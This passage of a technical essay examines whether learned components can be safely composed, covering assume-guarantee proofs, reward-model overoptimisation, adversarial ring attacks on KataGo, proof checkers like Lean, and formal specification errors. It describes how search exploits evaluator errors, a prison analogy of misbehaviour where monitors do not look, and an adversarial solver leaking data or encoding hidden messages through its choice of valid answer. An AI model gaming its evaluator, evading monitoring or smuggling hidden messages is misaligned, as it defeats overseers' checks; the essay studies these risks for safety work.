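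Independence matters because independent errors tend to partly cancel. If 10,000 terms are each wrong by 1 in an independent random direction, the total error will typically be about 100, the square root of 10,000. If they are all wrong in the same direction, it will be 10,000.

However, the assumption of independence needs justification, and nobody has proved it even for the prime factors. The account argues that when such an assumption fails, it fails for a reason that researchers could build into the estimate. It concedes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. In a composed system, independence between the learned parts would be just as hard to justify if they shared an origin, as Waymo's driver and Critic do.

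### The assume-guarantee rule

Software verification has a way of combining parts that doesn't require them to be independent. It is called assume-guarantee reasoning, and Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, propose it for systems that contain neural networks. The basic statement is a triple, ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩, where A is an assumption, M is a component and P is a property. It means that M satisfies P whenever its surroundings satisfy A. Engineers call the assumption and the guarantee together a contract. The simplest rule combines two triples:

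If ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩, then ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨P⟩.

Here "true" stands for an assumption that always holds, and M₁ ∥ M₂ is the system that runs both components together. So if M₁ satisfies P whenever A holds, and M₂ always satisfies A, then M₁ and M₂ together always satisfy P.

Suppose M₂ is a network that estimates the distance to a stationary obstacle ten times a second. M₁ is the rest of the car, including a written rule that applies full braking as soon as an estimate is 30 metres or less. The car approaches at 20 metres per second from more than 40 metres away, and full braking can slow it by 8 metres per second every second. P is the property that the car stops before it reaches the obstacle. A is the property that every estimate is within 2 metres of the true distance.

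The proof for M₁ doesn't depend on how the network works. The last estimate that didn't trigger the brakes was above 30 metres, so by A the true distance was above 28. The car travels 2 metres before the next estimate, which leaves more than 26. Stopping from speed v at deceleration a takes v²/2a = 400/16 = 25 metres, so the car stops with more than a metre to spare. Whoever verifies the network only has to prove A, which doesn't require knowing how the brakes work.

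The same calculation shows how much error the car can tolerate. If estimates can be wrong by up to 3 metres, more than 25 metres remain when braking starts. If they can be wrong by up to 4 metres, barely 24 may remain, and the car may hit the obstacle. Only overestimates are dangerous here, so the engineers could replace A with the weaker assumption that no estimate is more than 3 metres too high. The weaker assumption would be easier to prove, but a network that always returned 0 would satisfy it and make the car brake wherever it was. The engineers would need a second property to rule that out.

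A conclusion reached in this way depends on all its premises. On a wet road where the brakes slow the car by only 4 metres per second every second, stopping takes 50 metres, and the proof no longer applies. If engineers test the network instead of proving A, the guarantee for the whole car is also only empirical, as Păsăreanu and colleagues point out. At ten estimates a second, a network whose estimates are within range 99.99% of the time would still produce one out of range about every 17 minutes on average.

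Parts can also depend on each other. The network's error bound might hold only below 25 metres per second, because the image blurs at higher speeds, while the controller might keep the car below that speed only if the network's estimates are accurate. Both conditional statements are true of a car that is speeding with inaccurate estimates, so they don't by themselves prove that the car is safe. Engineers can solve this with induction over time. The car starts from rest, so the first estimate is accurate. If every estimate so far has been accurate, the speed stays below the limit until the next estimate, so that estimate is accurate too.

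Păsăreanu and colleagues recommend splitting the proof because verifying a whole autonomous system at once is probably intractable. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels can take 256^1,800,000 values. But splitting the proof doesn't make the network's part easy. In their example of a network that recognises traffic lights, the contract covers only the regions of possible images where a verifier has proved that the network gives the right answer. They also write that finding suitable assumptions is typically difficult manual work.

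### Which properties compose

Good properties of the parts carry over to the whole when engineers can state them as contracts at the interfaces between parts, each part's guarantees cover what the others assume, and the contracts together imply the property wanted from the whole. Transistors meet these conditions for some purposes. Engineers can prove that a circuit adds numbers correctly from a contract for each logic gate, such as that an AND gate outputs 1 exactly when both inputs are 1. In principle, they could go on to prove that a chip correctly carries out every multiplication and addition in a neural network. This would be a guarantee about the whole, but it would not help determine whether the network is deceptive, because nobody can write "not deceptive" as a formula about the inputs and outputs of gates.

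There is no known rule of this kind for benign intent. To use the triple, someone would have to prove that a part makes the whole system benign whenever the other parts are benign, but the heating and cooling agents show that a system can fail to be benign even when every part is. Wentworth makes an exception for highly capable agents, arguing informally that they would avoid such conflicts, but the argument gives engineers no condition to check.

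Understanding each part doesn't guarantee understanding the whole either. One engineer might understand a network and another the planner that uses it, while neither can predict what the two will do together. If the first engineer states and proves that the network's estimates are never more than 3 metres too high, the second can rely on that without understanding the network. But the second engineer learns nothing about any behaviour of the network that the first didn't think to state.

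## What does search do to the errors of a learned part?

A proven bound on a network's error still holds when a search chooses the inputs. But engineers often know only the average error, which is a poor guide when a search chooses the inputs. A program that scores many options and takes the highest will favour options that are good, but also options whose scores are too high. Auctions have the same problem, known as the "winner's curse", where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value.

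### The highest of many scores

Suppose that N options all have a true value of 0, and an evaluator scores each one with an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The option with the highest score is then the one with the largest error. Its expected error is about 1.5 for N = 10, 2.5 for N = 100 and 3.2 for N = 1,000. This grows roughly as √(2 ln N), reaching only about 4.9 for a million options.

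This can lead to bad decisions. Suppose the program could also choose an option known to be worth exactly 2. With 10 worthless options beside it, at least one outscores it about 21% of the time. With 100, this happens 90% of the time, and with 1,000 the program will almost certainly choose a worthless option.

Usually some options really are better than others, and a high score is then partly deserved. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much. If the score X̂ is the true value X plus an independent error Z, and both are normally distributed, then

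E[X | X̂ = x] = E[X] + (x − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

Suppose an option's score is its true value plus an error, and the two are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. An option is then worth half its score on average. The best of 1,000 scores will be about 4.6, so the winner will be worth about 2.3. The evaluator overrates it by about 2.3, but it is still far better than an option picked at random. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2, the top score rises to about 7.2 and the winner's true value drops to about 1.4. Under these assumptions, a longer search still finds better options on average, however noisy the evaluator is.

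The result depends on the errors having thin tails, which means that errors quickly become rarer as they get larger. A standard normal error exceeds 4 about once in 30,000 draws and 6 about once in a billion. With heavy tails, enormous errors remain common enough for a search to find them.

An evaluator may score 99.9% of options exactly right and give the rest scores that are far too high, by widely varying amounts. If the search comes across any of these overrated options, it will choose the one with the largest error, whatever its true value. If true values follow the standard normal distribution, the chosen option is worth about 1.5 on average when the search covers 10 options and 2.3 when it covers 100. With 1,000 options the average falls to 1.2, because the search has a 63% chance of meeting at least one overrated option. With 10,000 it is about 0, no better than a random choice.

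### Optimising against a reward model

Reward models show a similar rise and fall. Developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. They can then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, or generate n answers and keep the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-n sampling.

Measuring when a higher score starts to mean a worse answer would take a great many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team used most of these labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

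The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy's score continued to rise. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy and d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from the language model's original distribution. For best-of-n sampling the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. If it peaked at n = 30, the whole gain would be gone by about n = 46,000. The team chose the formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a curve of a different shape, but the gold score again rose and fell.

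The gold score cannot fall if the true values and the errors are independent and normally distributed, so Gao and colleagues concluded that the proxies' errors break those assumptions or that something else is also going wrong. Larger proxies and more data helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

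Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and, in the paper's model, provide no information about any others. The gain from the data therefore can't exceed the gain from choosing the best of those 2M answers. If true values are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the expected gain is at most

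σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the permitted divergence and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K is well above ln(pM), further optimisation brings no more benefit and risks making the answers worse. Collecting more data raises the limit very slowly. If p = 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises it by only about 38%.

The paper's experiments fit this pattern. A gold model with 70 billion parameters supplied up to 300,000 comparisons, and the researchers recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached with each proxy. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, while a straight line in M explained only 57.1%. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. Both this study and the earlier one used a reward model in place of human judges, so neither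 measured the point at which people would start to find the answers worse.

### Attacks on Go programs

An opponent in a game can steer a program towards positions that the program misjudges. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents to do this to KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Like AlphaZero, KataGo learns by self-play and combines a policy and a value network with Monte Carlo tree search. Each opponent learned from games against a frozen copy of KataGo, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The opponent could run that network on any position but could not see its weights.

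The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, although it was trained with only 0.13% as much computing as KataGo. The team then gave KataGo a hand-written rule against premature passing, and this attacker lost its next 1,000 games.

A new attacker, trained against the patched program, found a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures it. For most of the game KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often falls only one move before the capture. The attacker loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick from the attacker's games and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head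 start.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tests three defences. KataGo's developers had already adopted one of them in December 2022, starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. This stopped the original attacker, but a retrained one won 65% of games against the strongest network from the end of 2023. The developers added more positions, but another attacker won 56% of games against a network from May 2024.

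Tseng and colleagues also trained a defender and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. The final defender could beat the attackers from earlier rounds, but the ninth attacker still won 42% of games against it when the defender used 65,536 visits (search simulations) per move. They then replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. A ring attack beat the new program in 78% of games, also at 65,536 visits.

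A mixture of the two kinds of network looks more promising. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) used such a mixture to reduce the ring attack's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91% on 24 games from the original research. But the attacker in those games had trained against a different network. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack is easy, so the mixed network still needs to be tested against an attacker trained to beat it.

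More search reduced the attackers' win rates, though by very different amounts:

| Attack | Win rate with less search | Win rate with more search |
|---|---|---|
| Ring attack on the original KataGo (Wang and colleagues) | 97.3% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million visits |
| Retrained ring attack after KataGo's first defensive training (Wang and colleagues) | 47% at 4,096 visits | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
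| New ring attack after nine rounds of training (Tseng and colleagues) | 81% at 512 visits | 4% at 4,096 visits |

The figure for 10 million visits comes from only 50 games, and the figure for 100,000 visits from only 40. KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits, and 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. Search helped, but no practical amount of it would have protected the original program.

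### When more search helps

More search made KataGo harder to beat, but in best-of-n sampling it eventually made the answers chosen by the reward model worse. KataGo's search follows the exact rules of Go, so if it looks far enough ahead it will reach the capture itself, whatever the value network predicted. For the same reason, a planner that accepts only plans that reach the goal under exact rules can tolerate a poor learned heuristic. In best-of-n sampling, generating another answer gives no more information about the earlier ones and only adds one more that the reward model may score with a large error.

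How easily search corrects a mistake also depends on how deep the mistake is. One attack that Tseng and colleagues found makes KataGo give away two stones for no reason. A KataGo developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the defences, explained that this blind spot is only two or three moves deep, so search corrects it fairly easily. Fights involving rings can be much longer and vary enormously. They rarely occur in self-play, so the network has too few examples to learn from.

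A planner that uses a learned world model can't correct the model's errors by looking further ahead, because the model also predicts the consequences. Suppose a delivery robot's world model wrongly predicts that the robot can drive through a closed glass door. The quickest real route takes 60 seconds, while the route through the door appears to take 20. A planner that compares only a few routes may never consider the one through the door, but a planner that compares every route will choose it because it appears faster than any real route.

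Longer plans give a world model more chances to make an error. If the model predicts each step correctly 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, about 2% of 20-step plans will contain an error. If a planner compares 10,000 of these plans, about 200 will contain one. Most of the errors won't make a plan look better, but a single error that does may be enough to make the planner choose that plan.

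Waymo's replayed traffic could likewise teach a planner that it is always safe to merge into a gap that a real driver might close. Replanning after every step would limit the damage, since the robot would see that the door was closed when it got there. But replanning doesn't help if the first step is irreversible, and a safety proof based on a world model also has to account for the model's errors.

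### Useful parts and secure parts

Yudkowsky expects learned functions in general to fail under heavy optimisation. He argues that a network trained to do something will mostly do it but will have irregularities, which appear on inputs that look ordinary. A random sample of inputs will rarely reveal them, but a powerful search is much more likely to, because any output that achieves a difficult goal is unusual compared with a random one. He doesn't expect more computing power alone to remove the irregularities.

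Christiano answered that developers would train the network on the inputs their system generates until failures became rare. He worried more about failures that nobody could recover from, even if they happened in a laboratory. To prevent them, he hoped to train networks to keep a wide margin around anything catastrophic, which may be easier than getting every detail of the intended behaviour right. He also guessed that training on adversarial inputs would make networks robust if they had enough capacity and data.

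So far the Go results support Yudkowsky's view. Nine rounds of training on an attacker's games are close to what Christiano recommended. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the compute used to train the defender, still won 81% of games when the defender used 512 visits. But attacks became harder after each kind of defensive training, and Wang and colleagues think that much more of this training might make KataGo impractical to exploit. None of the defences tested Christiano's idea of a wide margin, which in Go might mean a program that avoids building rings at all.

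The post *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* distinguishes a useful system, which does its job under normal conditions, from a secure one, which continues to do it when a more powerful optimiser is looking for weaknesses. It compares an AI system to a prison whose staff start to watch one office where prisoners work. The prisoners behave well there and dig their tunnel in the office next door. Similarly, KataGo's rule against early passing stopped one attack, but the next attacker found another. KataGo was useful for years as a training partner for human players, apparently without anyone exploiting its weakness with rings.

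Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher whose views the post discusses, replied that developers should try to avoid creating powerful adversarial optimisation because security is so difficult. He wrote that they would still need very low failure rates, but would not have to defend the system against something searching for its failures.

### Searching less

In many composed systems people write the search, so they can limit how strongly it optimises a learned score. The simplest way is to compare fewer options. In the example with rare gross errors, the program did better with 100 options than with 1,000. However, the designers would have to know where to stop, and they could not work this out from the evaluator's scores, which keep rising after the true value has started to fall.

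Another way is to choose at random from the best-scoring tenth of the options, which alignment researchers call quantilising. This makes any given option at most ten times as likely to be chosen as it would be if the program chose at random from all the options. In the same example, the chance of picking a gross error is about 1%, and the chosen option is worth about 1.7 on average whether the program compares 1,000 options or 10,000. That is less than the best result from stopping early, but the designers don't need to find the best point to stop. A 1% chance is still far too high if the error could kill someone.

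Developers of language models often subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the KL divergence from the original model. When Gao and colleagues tried this, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, and it did not improve the score at any given divergence. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a more general case for limits. It gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable AI that pursues a fixed objective about outcomes will provably cause a catastrophe, even though simple or random behaviour would be safe. Limiting the AI's capabilities to the right level prevents the catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes. In practice, developers would have to find that level without first exceeding it.

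A designer can also penalise uncertainty. Suppose five evaluators give one plan scores of 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9, and another plan scores of 4, 6, 7, 8 and 20. The second plan has the higher average, 9 against 8. If the program subtracts the standard deviation of the scores from the average, the first plan ranks higher, with about 7.4 against 3.3. Aouad and colleagues cite research in which such methods reduced over-optimisation, though according to the title of one cited paper, groups of reward models do not eliminate it. The method fails when the evaluators make the same mistake. Human players have used ring attacks against several Go programs from different developers, so a group of those programs might agree on the wrong evaluation.

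Finally, a designer can leave out the evaluator and let a policy act directly. The running system then doesn't search for overrated plans, but an outside attacker can still search for the policy's errors. KataGo without search is such a policy, and it lost all 1,000 of its games against the ring attacker. If developers trained a policy to maximise a reward model's score, the training may already have exploited that model's errors, as it did in the reinforcement learning experiments by Gao and colleagues.

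## When is it enough to check what a learned part produces?

A search can exploit an evaluator's errors when the program has no other evidence of what an option is worth. For some tasks, the program has such evidence because it can test each result exactly. Designers can then pair an untrusted proposer with a small, carefully examined checker and use only the outputs the checker accepts. This is enough for safety if every output the checker might accept would be acceptable to users. The proposer then only has to be good enough to find an output that passes.

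### Finding and checking

Checking an answer can take far less work than finding it. A logical formula might have 100 true-or-false variables and 400 conditions of three parts each, such as "x₃ is true, or x₁₇ is false, or x₅₂ is true". There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible assignments of values, about 10³⁰, and no known method can quickly find one that meets every condition for all satisfiable formulas of this kind as the number of variables grows. But a program of a few lines can check a given assignment by looking up at most 1,200 values.

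Some claims are easier to check than others. One satisfying assignment proves that the formula has a solution. A proof that it has none must rule out all 2¹⁰⁰ assignments, and even the shortest such proof may be enormously long. Similarly, it is easy to check that a plan works but often hard to check that no better plan exists.

### A network and a proof kernel

In Lean, the formal language that AlphaProof uses, people usually build proofs from tactics, which are small programs that change the list of known facts and remaining goals. To prove that "P and Q" implies "Q and P", one tactic assumes P and Q, another splits the goal into Q and P, and a third closes each goal with the matching assumption. The tactics build a complete record of the argument, and Lean's trusted core, the kernel, checks that record. If a tactic used the assumption P to close the goal Q, Lean would reject the step.

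Hubert and colleagues describe AlphaProof's network, which has 3 billion parameters. It takes the current goals as input, suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain. Lean runs each suggestion, and the search discards those that fail. When a tactic splits a goal into several, the search has to prove all of them and gives priority to the one that looks hardest. Because Lean checks the tactics, neither the network's suggestions nor its estimates can cause a false theorem to be accepted. If an estimate is wrong, the search wastes time on a worse path.

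The version of Lean inside the search contains shortcuts that would be unacceptable in a finished proof. The team temporarily closes all but one goal with a placeholder that can "prove" anything, so that the search can work on one goal at a time. They also added an axiom that turns a proof that a claim is false into a proof of the claim, so that the search can disprove statements. Since "false" is itself a false statement, this axiom would yield a proof of "false", from which every statement follows. The team therefore runs a final check outside the search, in which the standard Lean program reads the original statement and the finished proof, and an extra command confirms that the proof relies only on Lean's three usual axioms.

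A checker can't guarantee that the proposer will find a correct answer. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof proved three of the five problems it attempted, after two to three days of extra training on variants of each, and solved neither of the combinatorics problems. On a set of past Olympiad problems, it solved 33.2% with two minutes per problem on one of Google's TPU chips, and 58.3% with 500 chip-days per problem. If the checker is sound, any extra proofs it accepts after a longer search are correct, which a reward model can't guarantee.

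More recent provers work in different ways but use the same checker. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Seed-Prover 1.5, a model trained to call tools, solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, while AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12. The checker can determine whether a proof is correct regardless of how the system that produced it was trained.

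### Manuscripts with and without formal proofs

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced many new results from an internal model. The 722 manuscripts came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, and OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

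OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected two related papers. OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Lean is good at catching sign errors, because a step with the wrong sign normally leaves its goal unproved.

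The strength of the evidence therefore varies greatly between results in the release. If a result has a Lean proof, readers mainly have to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper. Otherwise, they have to check the whole argument or trust that the model's argument is correct. In an earlier release, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company helped to formalise the proofs in Lean and took responsibility for their correctness.

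Formalising everything would take more work, though perhaps not a prohibitive amount. Mint reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to develop its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion, and then 17 hours to formalise and verify it. Most of those 17 hours probably went into writing the argument in Lean rather than running the kernel.

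Even a complete formal proof doesn't show that a result is new or important, as Techno-Science points out. It also doesn't show that the hypotheses are reasonable. A correctly proved theorem can be useless if it assumes something that is never true in the cases people care about.

### Plans and critics

In 2024, the planning researcher Subbarao Kambhampati and his colleagues proposed a similar design for planning, called LLM-Modulo. A language model generates a plan, a set of critics tests it, and any problems they find go back to the model, which tries again. One critic can be a plan validator, a program that checks the plan against a written description of what each action requires and changes.

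Suppose a robot has to put block A on block B, but block C is on top of A. The language model proposes lifting A and placing it on B. The validator reports that the first step fails because the robot can't lift a block with something on it. The model then proposes moving C to the table, lifting A and placing it on B. The validator checks these actions in order and confirms that each one is possible and that A ends up on B. It has to examine only the proposed plan, rather than every possible plan. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 10 billion plans of ten steps.

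If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of being valid, ten attempts will produce at least one valid plan about 89% of the time. A sound validator will reject all the invalid ones if the description of the actions is accurate. Suppose the designers replace the validator with a second language model that accepts every valid plan but also 5% of the invalid ones. About one in six accepted plans will then be invalid. On a harder task, where only 1% of the proposals are valid, about five in six accepted plans will be invalid. The approvals of a checker that makes occasional mistakes are therefore least reliable when the proposer is weakest, because nearly all the plans it checks are invalid.

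Developers now use similar loops to design software. *Event-B Agent* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model reads requirements in English and writes a mathematical model of the software. Theorem provers and other tools check the mathematical model, and the language model repairs it or the proofs when a check fails. The team tried the system on 27 systems with an average of about 182 proof obligations (statements the model's designer has to prove) each. It proved 97.86% of them, leaving about four unproved per system. An unproved obligation doesn't necessarily mean the model is wrong.

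### A learned estimate in A* search

A* is a standard method for finding the cheapest route to a goal. For each state n that it has reached but not yet explored, it computes

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the cost so far and h(n) is a heuristic's estimate of the remaining cost. It explores the state with the lowest f first, and stops when that state is the goal. Designers can train a network to supply h.

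Suppose there are two routes to the goal. The route through state A costs 4 to reach A and 6 more to finish, so its total cost is 10. The route through state B costs 5 and then 7, a total of 12. The network correctly estimates the remaining cost from B as 7, but it estimates the remaining cost from A as 9, which is 3 too high. The search then goes as follows:

1. A* reaches both states and computes f(A) = 4 + 9 = 13 and f(B) = 5 + 7 = 12.
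2. It explores B first and reaches the goal at a cost of 12. Nothing remains to be done there, so f(goal) = 12.
3. The goal now has the lowest f, because A still has 13. A* stops and returns the plan that costs 12.

A plan validator would accept this plan, because every action is possible and the last one reaches the goal. If users only need a plan that works, the network's error did no harm. If they need an optimal plan, this one is wrong, and the validator can't detect that.

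If the network had overestimated by only 1, A* would have computed f(A) = 11, explored A before B and found the plan that costs 10. In general, if the network never overestimates the remaining cost by more than ε on the best route, A* returns a plan that costs at most ε more than the best one. Until A* finishes the best route, some state on it is still waiting to be explored with an f of at most the best cost plus ε, so A* won't stop at a plan that costs more than that. This assumes that A* reconsiders a state when it finds a cheaper way to reach it. In the example ε is 3, so the plan can't cost more than 13. But somebody has to prove the bound on the network's error before anyone can rely on this limit.

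Designers don't need that proof if the network doesn't decide when the search stops. The program still uses the network to choose which states to explore first, but it uses a written lower bound on the remaining cost to check whether a cheaper plan is possible. The crudest lower bound is 0. When the program finds the plan that costs 12, the path to A has cost only 4, so a cheaper plan might exist. The program keeps searching and finds the plan that costs 10. This works whatever the network returns, but with a weak lower bound the program may have to explore a large part of the search space.

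Designers could also let the network discard states it classifies as dead ends. If it wrongly discards A and B, the program will report that no plan exists. The standard the network must meet therefore depends on whether users need a valid plan, an optimal plan or a guarantee of finding a plan if one exists.

### When the formal statement is wrong

A checker tests an output against a formal statement, which a person or a model has to write. AlphaProof's training used a language model to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. Hubert and colleagues report that a panel of about three Lean experts judged 60% of the model's translations correct for 50 representative Olympiad problems and 64% for 50 Putnam problems. The Olympiad rate was 81.3% in algebra but only 33.3% in combinatorics. These translations had already been through automatic filters, including a majority vote and quick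 attempts to prove or disprove them.

The translation errors did little harm in training, because AlphaProof can still practise on a mistranslated problem. At the Olympiad, a proof of the wrong statement would have been worthless, so experts translated the problems by hand.

Searching for proofs can make the problem worse, because some wrong statements are easier to prove than the right ones. For instance, if a translation contains two contradictory assumptions, anything follows from them. Suppose 60% of the translations are correct, and a prover can prove 30% of the correct statements but 60% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 problems, it will prove 18 correct statements and 24 wrong ones. Lean will accept all 42 proofs, but more than half will prove the wrong theorem.

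In an example from Wang and colleagues, the task was to write a formal model of an algorithm that finds the smallest value of a function. An earlier tool, PAT-Agent, wrote a model that could stop only when a certain variable equalled the minimum. But that variable started at 3 and never changed, so the model worked only when the minimum was 3. It still passed model checking, a method that explores the states a model can reach. The language model GPT-5 instead wrote a version that could stop at any position, even if the value there was not the smallest.

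The team counts a model as correct only if it covers every requirement and every proof obligation has a proof. A prover can check the proof obligations, but a person has to check the coverage by reading each formula and its English requirement to see whether they mean the same thing.

The same problem affects systems that apply logic to documents. In *CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a language model extracts facts from a text, and a logic engine derives the answer from them. A correct derivation from a misread fact still gives a wrong answer. The system guards against this partly by limiting what the model can write. In a dispute about a lease, for example, the model might be allowed to record that the tenant gave notice in May but not that the lease has ended, which only the rules can establish. This prevents the model from writing a conclusion into the premises, but the model can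 still get the date wrong.

The system can also read the text twice, compare the answers and recheck the facts against the source. On a set of questions about contracts, the comparison missed some of a DeepSeek model's wrong answers. Rechecking the facts removed a quarter of those, but it also left more questions unanswered.

More readings can't remove an error that the model makes every time. Li and colleagues suppose that on a share β of questions, independent readings tend to produce the same wrong answer. With k readings and a majority vote, the chance of giving a wrong answer is between

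β(1 − e^(−2k(½ − σ)²)) and β + e^(−2kδ²).

On the questions that the model tends to misread, each reading avoids the shared error with probability at most σ < ½. On all other questions, each reading is correct with probability at least ½ + δ. As k grows, both limits approach β. If the model consistently misreads 5% of the questions, even a thousand readings will leave an error rate of about 5%. A second model might not share these misreadings, but it might if it learned from similar data. The meanings of symbols that a perceiver extracts from images may be wrong in the same systematic way.

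### Faulty and missing checkers

Checkers, like other programs, have bugs, and a search for something the checker will accept can also find a bug in it. If developers train the proposer on the checker's verdicts, the training will reward a false proof that passes because of a bug as much as a real proof. Keeping the checker small helps because people can then examine all of it. A second checker, written independently, also helps because a false proof would have to pass both.

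A proposal can cause problems even if the checker rejects it, because checking may involve running it. AlphaProof's tactics are small programs, and one that tried to compute with an enormous number could tie up the machine. The team therefore limited how long each tactic could run and how large its numbers could be.

Many tasks can be checked only in part. *Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to translate each step of an ordinary mathematical solution into a Lean statement, which an automated prover then tries to prove. If the prover fails, the step may be wrong, the translation may be wrong, or the prover may have run out of attempts. Steps in geometry and combinatorics can also be hard to express in Lean. Rejecting every solution with an unproved step would therefore discard many good ones, so a small network instead turns the pattern of successes and failures into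 a score. The system combines this score with a reward model's score to choose one of five answers. This improved accuracy, but the checker is now only part of an evaluator, so the chosen answer is not guaranteed to be correct.

Other tasks have no formal test. Hubert and colleagues note that research in mathematics involves building new theories as well as solving problems. Lean can verify every theorem about a new concept, but it can't determine whether the concept is interesting. A prover also has time to reject a million proposals, while a driverless car must act within a fraction of a second, so a check on the car also needs a safe action to fall back on.

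### A solver built by an adversary

Even a perfect checker may not be enough if the proposer is malicious. Christiano and Dai disagreed about this in the comments on *Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda*, where they discussed opaque SAT solvers, programs that look for values that make a logical formula true. Christiano doubted that a powerful adversary's solutions would be safe for anything, even if people could verify them. Dai then asked whether people could at least use such a solver to break encryption.

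Christiano didn't explain his doubt, but there is a good argument for it. If a formula has many solutions, the solver determines which one the user gets. Suppose engineers write a formula that describes a circuit for multiplying numbers. Many circuits satisfy it, and an adversary could pick one that multiplies correctly but also leaks secret data through its power consumption. The circuit would pass the engineers' check because the formula doesn't cover power consumption. The choice of solution can also carry a message. If there are 2⁸⁰ solutions, it can encode 80 bits, enough for ten characters of text.

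Dai's example works because breaking encryption can leave the solver almost no choice. Suppose someone has 256 bits of a message in both original and encrypted form, and wants the 128-bit key. Each wrong key has about a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of matching all the known bits, so the expected number of wrong keys that match is about 2¹²⁸ × 2⁻²⁵⁶ = 2⁻¹²⁸. The solver can return the right key or refuse to answer, but it can't return a harmful alternative. With only 64 known bits, about 2⁶⁴ wrong keys would match, and the solver could choose among them.

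Dai was therefore right that some uses are safe, at least with respect to the solver's answer. But Christiano's worry applies to much of what people want from powerful AI, because many different plans, programs or designs would usually pass the same check. Mathematical proofs are closer to Dai's example. If people only want to know whether a theorem is true, it doesn't matter which valid proof the prover finds. It could matter if they study the proof to learn new methods, as Dai's example of a misleading textbook suggests.

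Designers can reduce the solver's choice by adding conditions to the formula. They can add these at random, so that only a few solutions remain, chosen mostly by chance. A solver that is free to refuse could still influence the result by answering only for some sets of conditions. Designers could also demand the first solution in some fixed order, which would leave no choice at all. But they would then need a proof that no earlier solution exists, and such claims can be very hard to check.

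## How is a neural network proven to meet a specification?

Checking outputs one at a time requires a fast test and something safe to do when an output fails it. For some networks, engineers can instead prove in advance that every output will be acceptable. They specify a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and a verifier tries to show that the network f satisfies

f(x) ∈ Y for every x ∈ X.

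For the braking network, X contains the short distances and high speeds that its specification covers, and Y contains every force of at least half the maximum. For image classifiers, researchers mostly study local robustness, where X contains every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel, and Y contains the outputs that give the photograph's correct label.

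A verifier looks for a counterexample, an input in X whose output lies outside Y. If it finds one, the property is false, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on that input. If it shows that no counterexample exists, the property holds.

### Two cases for every unit

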